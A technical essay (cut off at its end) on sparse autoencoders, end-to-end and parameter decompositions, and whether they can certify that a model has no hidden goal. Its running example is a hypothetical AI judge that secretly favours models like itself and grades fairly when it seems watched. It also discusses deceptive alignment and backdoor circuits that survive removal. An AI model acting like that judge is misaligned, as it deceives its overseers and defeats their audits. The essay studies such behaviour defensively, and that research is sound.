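# Functionally faithful decompositions of neural networks, and whether they can certify absence

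## Decompositions, reconstruction error and why the training objective matters

A decomposition of a neural network describes the network as a collection of smaller parts that a person can examine one at a time. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and none of them comes with a label. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those weights compute, and most of their methods begin by splitting the network, or its internal states, into pieces. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers usually train to reproduce the network's internal states. Several newer methods are designed instead to preserve what the network does with those states.

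The difference matters most to someone who wants to use a decomposition as evidence that a model lacks something. Suppose a company proposes using a language model to grade other models for safety. If training had left this judge with a goal of its own, such as favouring models that resemble it, its verdicts would be biased, but it might still grade fairly whenever it appeared to be under test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that standard behavioural measures such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish while holding a different goal. An auditor therefore has reason to examine the model's internals. How much to trust a claim like "we decomposed this model and found no hidden goal" then depends on what the decomposition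 left out and whether the missing part could have mattered.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers use in their own computations. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, this vector has 768 entries. Interpretability researchers want to use activations to identify which properties of the text the network is representing or using. They call these properties features.

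In large language models, it seems rare for an entry, or neuron, to stand for just one feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that are rarely active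 seldom interfere with each other in this way. Networks with more dimensions can store many more features with little interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Superposition would let them do this, but Barez and colleagues list it among the field's hypotheses. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) say in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful whether or not the hypothesis is true.

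### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Evidence of superposition in toy models, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts, prompted researchers to apply dictionary learning, an older technique that expresses data as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An SAE is a small network that does this. Write x for an activation with n entries and M for the size of the dictionary, where M is much larger than n. The encoder and decoder are then

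f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The encoder turns x into f, a list of M numbers that are zero or positive, and each position in the list is one latent. The decoder multiplies each column of D, called a dictionary vector, by its latent's value and adds up the results to give x̂, the reconstruction. In the GPT-2 small experiments in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the dictionary started with 46,080 vectors, and one standard SAE used about 69 of them on an average token.

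The standard loss for one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction term. The sum of the latents is a sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of latents active per token. But a count does not change smoothly as the weights change, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly and uses the sum as a substitute. Training also holds every dictionary vector to length one. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, a rule known as TopK.

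This reconstruction loss does not measure how errors affect the rest of the network. It penalizes an error of a given length equally whether the error lies in a direction that determines the next word or in one that no later layer uses. A latent may therefore match a feature of the network or only a pattern in the data passed through it.

### Measuring what a decomposition loses

Reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Papers usually report it as the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Figures vary widely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites at least 65% for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report 99.6% for GPT-2. Some papers call the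 unexplained remainder "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the term covers several quantities, some of which do not measure activation variance, so the published numbers are not interchangeable.

To measure the effect on the network itself, one runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces x with x̂, and runs the remaining layers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the resulting system an SAE-based proxy for the model. There are two common ways to compare its output with the original model's.

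Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(probability), taken over the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The cross-entropy increase is how much this figure rises when the reconstruction stands in for the activation. KL divergence ignores the right answer and compares the two output distributions with each other. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after the replacement, then

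KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence guarantees similar predictions, because the probability of any event under p and under q can differ by at most √(KL/2). *FACE* (2025), which extracts concepts from classifiers, uses this bound to justify a KL term in its loss, since low reconstruction error alone does not guarantee similar predictions.

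Ablation means removing or shrinking a part of the network to see whether the output changes. An experimenter can set the part to zero, scale it down, or swap in its value from an unrelated input. Replacing x with x̂ is also an ablation, since it removes everything the dictionary failed to capture. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this idea to define loss recovered, a percentage that is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% when the whole activation is replaced with zeros.

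### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The large one has a standard deviation of 10, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The small one is either +0.5 or −0.5, equally often, and the network multiplies it by 8 to get the logit of a yes/no answer (the number that the last step converts into a probability). The logit is therefore +4 or −4, and the probability of "yes" is 98.2% or 1.8%. The network could be the judge from the opening, with "yes" as a passing grade and the small coordinate recording whether the model under review resembles the judge.

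Now allow a dictionary two latents, one for each sign of a coordinate, with one in use at a time. It can keep one coordinate and must replace the other with its average, which is zero. The variances are 100 and 0.25, so a dictionary that keeps the large coordinate explains 100/100.25, or 99.75%, of the variance. It also wipes out the answer. The logit becomes zero on every input, the probability of "yes" becomes 50%, and the KL divergence is

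0.982 ln(0.982/0.5) + 0.018 ln(0.018/0.5) ≈ 0.60 nats

Loss recovered is 0%, because for this network the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. A dictionary that keeps the small coordinate explains only 0.25% of the variance but has a KL divergence of exactly zero. The two dictionaries have the same size and L0, but minimizing squared error selects the one that recovers none of the loss.

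Cross-entropy can mislead here as well. Suppose the correct grade has nothing to do with whether the two models are alike, so the small coordinate predicts it no better than a coin flip. The original network is then confidently wrong half the time, with a cross-entropy of about 2.02 nats. After the dictionary deletes the small coordinate, the cross-entropy falls to 0.69, while the KL divergence is still 0.60. Judged by cross-entropy, the decomposition has improved the network, but it has removed the bias that the auditor was looking for.

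Parts of this toy case also occur in real models. Braun and colleagues examined the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2 small's activations just before layer 10. They replaced the component along that direction with a value from unrelated text at every position after the first, and the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other direction in the top 30. The standard SAE still reproduced the component accurately, and a cluster of 593 of its latents pointed away from that direction.

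Delisle and Tan show that one large direction can badly distort the explained-variance score. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error everywhere else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). In the two-coordinate example the factor is 401, so a reported error of 0.25% corresponds to a 100% error in the smaller coordinate. Unlike the large coordinate in that example, the dominant direction in these models is probably used by the network, since earlier work ties these very large values to the way attention operates.

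Functional faithfulness is the degree to which a decomposition preserves what the network computes, as opposed to what its activations look like. In the example, the dictionary that keeps the small coordinate is perfectly faithful, while the one that explains 99.75% of the variance is hardly faithful at all. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different information, even in two dimensions, so these two metrics together cannot determine how faithful a decomposition is.

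A low average KL divergence on ordinary text can also hide damage to a specific behaviour, especially a rare one. Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra term to preserve whatever a newly fitted linear model could predict from the activation. Their output KL on ordinary web text was 1% to 3% lower than that of matched standard SAEs, but their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse on prompts that test whether the model picks the right name to complete a sentence. If a decomposition misses a mechanism that acts on one token in a thousand, and this adds 0.60 nats of KL on each of those tokens, the average rises by only 0.0006 nats.

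### Activations, outputs and weights

A method can train its parts to match the network's activations, outputs or weights. The standard SAE matches activations. The gated SAE (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) and the Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) redesign the SAE, but their losses still compare an activation with its reconstruction. The end-to-end SAE of Braun and colleagues replaces that comparison with the KL divergence between the network's outputs with and without the reconstruction inserted, which in the example would favour the small coordinate.

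Other methods split the weights, rather than the activations, into parts that add up to the original weights. In the example, the weights that produce the logit are the pair (0, 8), and the zero shows that the large coordinate has no effect. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that matching the weights is a stricter target than matching behaviour, because parts that sum to the network's weights must together behave as the network does, while two different sets of weights can behave alike.

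A correct sum does not make the individual parts meaningful. The pairs (3, 4) and (−3, 4) also add up to (0, 8), but ablating either one leaves a logit that swings by 30 or more with a coordinate the real network ignores. The weight-splitting methods therefore also compare outputs with some of the parts ablated. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method of that 2025 paper, runs the network on only the parts that seem most important for the input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents its successor, SPD, which breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and ablates the unimportant ones by random amounts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents VPD, which adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. VPD's developers still call good reconstruction of the output "necessary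 (though not sufficient)" for having found the network's real mechanisms.

| Main target | Method | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Standard SAE | An activation and its reconstruction |
| Activations | Gated SAE | The same, with separate steps for choosing latents and setting their sizes |
| Activations | Matryoshka SAE | An activation and several reconstructions, from nested dictionaries |
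| Outputs | End-to-end SAE | Output distributions with and without the SAE in place; one version adds later activations |
| Weights | APD | The weights and the sum of the parts; outputs using only the most important parts |
| Weights | SPD | The weights and the sum of the parts; outputs under random ablation |
| Weights | VPD | The weights and the sum of the parts; outputs under random and worst-case ablation |

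The categories can overlap. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train one set of parts both to reconstruct activations and to reproduce what a single weight matrix does to them. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that activations narrow the choice to parts the model uses. The method matches each matrix at its own output, so it doesn't need to trace every error through to the end of the network. This helped them apply it to single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, compared with 67 million in the language model that VPD decomposed.

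## What must be true before absence can be inferred

An auditor can show that a network has a hidden goal with one good example, such as an input on which part of the network turns a failing grade into a pass for the wrong reason. Ruling out a hidden goal is much harder. An absence claim, which is a claim that the network contains no mechanism of a stated kind, is false if there is a single exception, so the auditor has to establish that no part or combination of parts serves the goal on any input.

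Behavioural tests have this asymmetry too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a model that can make all of its evaluator's distinctions, and more, can answer as though it could not make the extra ones. No behavioural evaluator can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. A safety case that uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. Examining the internals is one way to avoid that assumption, but a tool that gives the same reading for two different internal states cannot show which one the model is in.

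### The hope of listing every feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues explained why superposition mattered for safety. They wanted good reason to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought the most promising approach was to list all of its features. They called this a "universal quantifier", the logician's term for "for every", over the basic units of the network's computation. With a full list, researchers could begin to say that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist, and they might also catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

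In a network without superposition, the list of features is the list of neurons. With superposition, researchers must first recover the features' directions. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be difficult because nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and because many features are very rare. For example, language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

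The hope persisted for some years despite these worries. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that an "MRI for AI" might be five to ten years away. Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier that it was giving such work lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on full understanding through decomposition, and now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real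 incidents and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These are reasons for urgency and don't show that a full list is impossible, but an auditor in late 2026 cannot expect to have one.

Even a full list would not settle the matter. To get from "we read the parts and found no hidden goal" to "there is no hidden goal", an auditor needs four conditions to hold:

1. Coverage: nothing that affects the network's behaviour lies outside the listed parts. Otherwise the goal may sit in the remainder, which nobody has read.
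2. Ablation faithfulness: the auditor really can remove the parts that the decomposition marks as unused, in any combination, without changing the output. Otherwise the goal may work through parts that the auditor skipped.
3. Input range: the claim holds on the inputs where the goal would act. Otherwise the auditor may have watched the network only while the goal lay dormant.
4. Correct reading: the auditor has understood each part and how the parts combine. Otherwise the auditor may have looked straight at the goal and taken it for something else.

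### Coverage

Mahran's argument about readings applies to an SAE. If two activations produce the same latents, any verdict based only on the latents must be the same for both. In the two-coordinate example, an auditor who sees only the latents of the dictionary that keeps the large coordinate cannot tell whether the judge recognised a model like itself.

A decomposition can also leave out whole sections of the network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. They traced the answer to 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens, but did not analyse the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks left the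 model unable to do the task. The account of the attention heads could therefore be right in every detail and still omit a mechanism in the MLP blocks.

Auditors may narrow the coverage further by choosing which latents to examine. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. The search supports a claim about only those 1,000 latents, because a latent outside the selection, perhaps one with a harmless description, could help produce the deception.

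### Ablation faithfulness

The 26 heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's components responsible for some behaviour. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about unrelated names. They measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The full model's average gap was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, so it kept 87% of the performance.

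Three of the heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three shrank the gap by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which do not normally do this job, had taken over. Someone who judged the heads by that ablation alone would have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. An account of just one of them passes the faithfulness test perfectly and misses half of the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test. Let M be the full model, C the proposed circuit, and F the average logit gap. For every set K of parts taken from C, the incompleteness score

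|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example of the two identical circuits, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. The proposed account then has nothing left to work with, while the model carries on using the other circuit, so the score is large.

Testing every subset K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole families of heads, and every score was small. When they built K one piece at a time, always adding the piece that raised the score most, they reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. An auditor who had stopped at random subsets would have accepted an incomplete circuit. Ordinary faithfulness didn't reliably indicate completeness either. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did, but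 even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

The choice of which parts to remove together matters for decompositions in general, because each decomposition implies that most of its parts are irrelevant on a given input. Suppose a decomposition marks 1,000 parts as unused, but 500 of them each raise a logit by 0.01 and the other 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing any one part, or all 1,000, changes almost nothing. Removing a random half typically moves the logit by about 0.16. But removing only the 500 that raise the logit lowers it by 5, which is enough to reverse a confident answer.

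Wang and colleagues think that perfectly redundant circuits are unlikely, and they suspect that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. A backup that acts only after an ablation does nothing in the intact model, but it matters more when a developer removes a harmful mechanism and then claims that the model is clean. Barez and colleagues warn that a deceptive circuit could be reported as completely removed when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

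### Input range

Claims about a network's parts usually rest on how those parts behaved on some collection of text, and a small change in the text can change the result. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small identifies the right name partly by detecting which name is repeated. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence instead repeated the name that was already repeated, the share was 0.4%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

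This issue was central to a debate in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the neurons in MLP blocks are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

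In reply, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that what such results show depends entirely on the prompts and documents used to obtain them. Interpretability is supposed to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The post proposes testing on five kinds of text: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, "glitch" strings that trigger strange behaviour, documents that developers emphasised in training (such as system prompts), and malicious prompts.

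The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the neuron descriptions fail on any of these. But one of Goodfire's own results gives the worry some support. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so even a corpus that large didn't capture the neurons' full range of responses.

The judge is a harder case than most because ordinary web text contains few situations in which its hidden preference would affect its behavior. Elhage and colleagues had already written that safety claims need accounts of the network that hold across its full range of inputs and beyond it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an explanation that uses the fewest variables may omit some that matter on rare inputs. It recommends combining completeness tests with prompts designed to reveal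 alternative mechanisms.

### Correct reading

Auditors often rely on automatic labels, which another language model writes from examples of text that activates a part. Such a label can accurately describe when the part activates and still miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output toward "John", both for the fourth Gospel's author and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

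Labels for deception have been similarly unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested latents from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, on transcripts of a game in which models plainly lied. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples, and only one, for secrecy, activated reliably. The SAEs may still have had a latent for lying that the researchers missed, since they chose latents by their labels. But an auditor who chose latents the same way and found them inactive might have concluded that the models were honest.

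Understanding each part separately may not be enough either. Suppose that one latent, a, is +1 or −1 depending on the style of the answer under review, and another, b, is +1 or −1 depending on the style of the answer the judge would have given. Both have harmless labels. If the logit for a passing grade is 4ab, it is +4 when the styles match and −4 when they differ, so the judge favours answers in its own style. But each latent's average effect on the grade is zero if the other is equally often +1 and −1, so an auditor would find the favouritism only by considering the two together.

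Careful researchers can misread even very small networks. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, and in 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest network the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The center's researchers put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but failed to understand it fully. Their standard is very high, since an explanation must account for the network's accuracy with almost no surprise left over. An auditor looking for one kind of goal could manage with a less complete explanation, but would need it for a network with billions of parameters.

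### Averages, small fractions and every input

Absence claims also differ in strength. An auditor might claim that a decomposition matches the network on the average input, that a behaviour is absent on all but a small fraction of inputs, or that it is absent on every input.

Rare errors almost disappear in a mean KL, as in the earlier case of one token in a thousand, and much larger ones can too. Suppose that on one token in a million, a hidden mechanism makes the network almost certain of a word, and that the decomposition misses the mechanism and gives the word a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The KL divergence on that token is 10 nats, a drastic change. The contribution to the mean is

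10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

This is a thousandth of the 0.01 nats that it cost to interfere with GPT-2 small's direction of greatest variance.

Because KL divergence is never negative, its mean does limit how often large errors can occur. If the mean is m, the KL can reach t nats on at most a fraction m/t of tokens. A mean of 0.01 nats allows a 10-nat error on up to one token in a thousand. If each of ten million judgments depended on a single token, up to 10,000 of them could have an error that large.

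Goodfire's best-known figure is also an average. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network that switch on for only some tokens, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that would be a rise of 0.058 nats, which could come entirely from a 10-nat increase on one token in about 170. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a larger model therefore has more neurons to examine on each token, and the test still doesn't show how much the loss rises on the worst tokens.

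An auditor can support a claim about all but a small fraction of inputs by testing a random sample. If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if the behaviour never appears, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. A million samples without the behaviour put the limit at about three in a million, which still allows about 30 cases in ten million judgments. Lowering the limit to one case in ten million would take about 30 million such samples.

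This calculation assumes that the samples resemble the judge's real work and that the auditor would recognise the behaviour whenever it appeared. If the auditor recognises only a fraction s of cases, the limit becomes 3/(sn). At s = 0.1, a million samples that look clean are consistent with up to 300 cases in ten million judgments. Auditors can try to estimate s on models with a planted goal, a hidden objective that researchers have deliberately trained in. Such corrections don't help if the goal acts only on inputs that the sample could not have included.

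Understanding a network's structure might eventually give better estimates than random sampling. Hilton describes estimates that are deduced from the structure rather than generalised from examples, and lists estimating very low probabilities as one use for them. The center conjectures that some such method can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The networks in its collection have at most 1,408 parameters, but Hilton says that matching sampling on most of the larger ones would be a major research breakthrough.

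Testing can establish a claim about every input only if the auditor tests them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens, so in practice the claim needs a mathematical proof about the network.

### When a bounded claim is enough

One could reply that few auditors need to prove that a model has no hidden goals at all. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, points out that how complete an explanation must be depends on its use. Researchers should therefore state which aspects of the model's behaviour an explanation covers and why that scope is sufficient. Shone and Dunlap, for example, limit one finding to the cases they sampled, reporting that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in "about 1% or fewer" of them.

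The company with the judge could ask for something similarly modest. Suppose it uses one fixed prompt, cares only about favouritism toward similar models, and can tolerate 100 wrongful passes in ten million because of later checks. The acceptable rate is then one in 100,000, and 300,000 clean samples would be enough, provided they resemble the real work and the auditor can recognise a wrongful pass. Less is also required of the decomposition, because the auditor can concentrate on whatever lets information about similarity reach the final grade. Coverage still matters, because that information might travel through the remainder.

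This is reasonable, and it may be enough for many uses of a model. It works less well for this judge because the models under review write part of its input. A capable model could search for wording that triggers the favouritism in order to pass, and the rate in a random sample would then be a poor guide to the rate in use. The company would need a claim about everything those models could write, though it can shrink that set by restricting what they may submit. If there are 1,000 fixed questions with four permitted one-letter answers each, there are only 4,000 possible prompts, and the auditor can run the judge on every one without decomposing anything. Most grading involves much longer answers, which make the possible prompts too numerous to test this way.

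## Training a dictionary on the model's output

In the two-coordinate example, an ordinary SAE kept the large coordinate and destroyed the judge's answer, because its training did not depend on how the rest of the network used the activation. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end training keeps the usual encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but scores each reconstruction by its effect on the network's predictions.

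### The two losses

The procedure starts by freezing the network's weights, so that only the SAE can change. The network runs on a passage of text and produces an output distribution p for each token. It then runs again with the SAE's output x̂ in place of the activation x at one chosen layer, which gives a second distribution q. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

KL(p, q) + φ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

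The constant φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, as λ did in the standard loss. This new loss has no term comparing x with x̂, so the SAE can change the activation in any way that does not affect the model's predictions.

Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this freedom. The SAE might get the right output by sending the later layers through a computation that the original network doesn't perform. Their second loss therefore adds a downstream reconstruction term:

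KL(p, q) + φ(f₁ + … + f_M) + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

L is the number of layers, l is the layer with the SAE, and the sum runs over the later layers k. The term compares each layer's activation in the original run, x⁽ᵏ⁾, with its activation after the replacement, x̂⁽ᵏ⁾, and β sets the term's weight. Because the term leaves out layer l, the SAE can discard information there that the later layers don't use.

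Researchers already judged SAEs by the loss in predictive performance, and one might object that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for that directly. This is a fair reply if the SAE preserves the output through the same computation that the network uses to produce it, but we can't tell whether it does from the output alone.

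### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers numbered from zero. Each SAE began with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. For a detailed comparison, the researchers picked three SAEs that raised the network's cross-entropy, normally 3.139, by similar amounts.

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Cross-entropy increase |
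|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The plain end-to-end SAE matched the ordinary SAE with well under half as many active latents per token. When both had about 40 active latents per token, the ordinary SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.228 and the plain end-to-end SAE by 0.099. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results, as did a much smaller model trained on simple stories.

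End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training, since every step requires running the network's later layers and passing gradients back through them. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because giving the ordinary SAE a dictionary two-thirds larger or twice as much training text made no noticeable difference.

Some of the ordinary SAE's extra latents separated cases whose differences may not matter for the model's output. It had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by", whereas the corresponding latents in the downstream version responded to "by" or "from" across many contexts. Vectors in the ordinary dictionary were also closer to their neighbours, as one would expect if training had split broad latents into narrow ones.

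The smaller dictionaries were no harder to interpret, at least by an automatic test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each latent from five passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other passages. Braun and colleagues compared about 200 latents from each ordinary SAE with about 200 from each SAE trained with the downstream term. When the SAEs had similar L0, their average scores did not differ significantly. When they had similar cross-entropy increases, the SAEs trained with the downstream term scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

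### The right output by another route

The plain end-to-end SAE increased cross-entropy by almost the same amount as the ordinary SAE, but it produced much larger errors in the activations at every later layer. As Braun and colleagues had feared, the network was reaching similar predictions through internal states quite unlike its usual ones.

A small change to the two-coordinate example shows how the loss can encourage this. The activation now has a third coordinate, which is always zero on the text in question, but which the network also multiplies by 8 because it matters on other text. The logit is then 8 times the sum of the small coordinate and the third one. To produce a logit of 4, a latent whose dictionary vector points along the small coordinate needs a value of 0.5. If the vector instead points halfway between the two coordinates, both contribute, and a value of about 0.35 is enough.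 The KL divergence is zero either way, but the second solution has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore turns the latent's vector partly toward a coordinate that the original network never used on this text, and an auditor who reads the dictionary will misunderstand how the judge works.

Some of the drift in GPT-2 small occurred because the reconstructed activations were too short. The network rescales an activation before each layer uses it, so a much shorter vector can have nearly the same effect. At positions after the first token of a passage, the plain end-to-end SAE's output at layer 6 was on average 31% as long as the original activation, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. Correcting for length reduced the errors considerably, but the end-to-end reconstructions were still worse than the ordinary SAE's. The shrinkage also affects later layers, because each adds its output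 to the activation, and a shorter activation makes up less of the total.

The downstream term reduced the errors in the later layers to a level very similar to the ordinary SAE's. It also kept the advantage in sparsity, since the two end-to-end versions needed about as many latents as each other for a given level of performance over a range of settings. But it compromises on the original aim, because an SAE can now lower its loss by reproducing parts of later activations that have no effect on the output. It also adds a constant to tune, β, which Braun and colleagues set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10.

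The term also doesn't make the SAE faithful at its own layer. At layer 10, the downstream version reproduced the direction of greatest variance almost perfectly on the first token of a passage (correlation 0.996) but poorly on other tokens (0.262). That is probably a good tradeoff for ordinary text, where this direction has little effect on the output.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether pushing an activation along the directions found by end-to-end training changes the output a lot, as it should if those directions matter most to the network. Using Braun and colleagues' SAEs at layer 6, they added the dictionary vectors of latents that were inactive in a passage to the activation at increasing lengths. At an L0 of about 30, the plain end-to-end vectors had the smallest effect. The downstream version's vectors also had less effect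 than the ordinary ones over short distances, though the gap narrowed as the distance grew.

This is evidence against a simple reading of "functionally important", but it is not decisive. Lee and Heimersheim note that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE explains more of the network's performance with the same number of active latents. They also moved activations along latent directions in contexts where those latents are normally inactive, which may reveal little about what the latents do when active.

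The problem of alternative routes gets worse when a decomposition replaces several layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues examined this with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts its output as a sum of a few dictionary vectors. They trained transcoders on output KL for all four MLP blocks of a small language model. In one version, each transcoder received the clean activation from the original network. In the other, it received an activation that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it.

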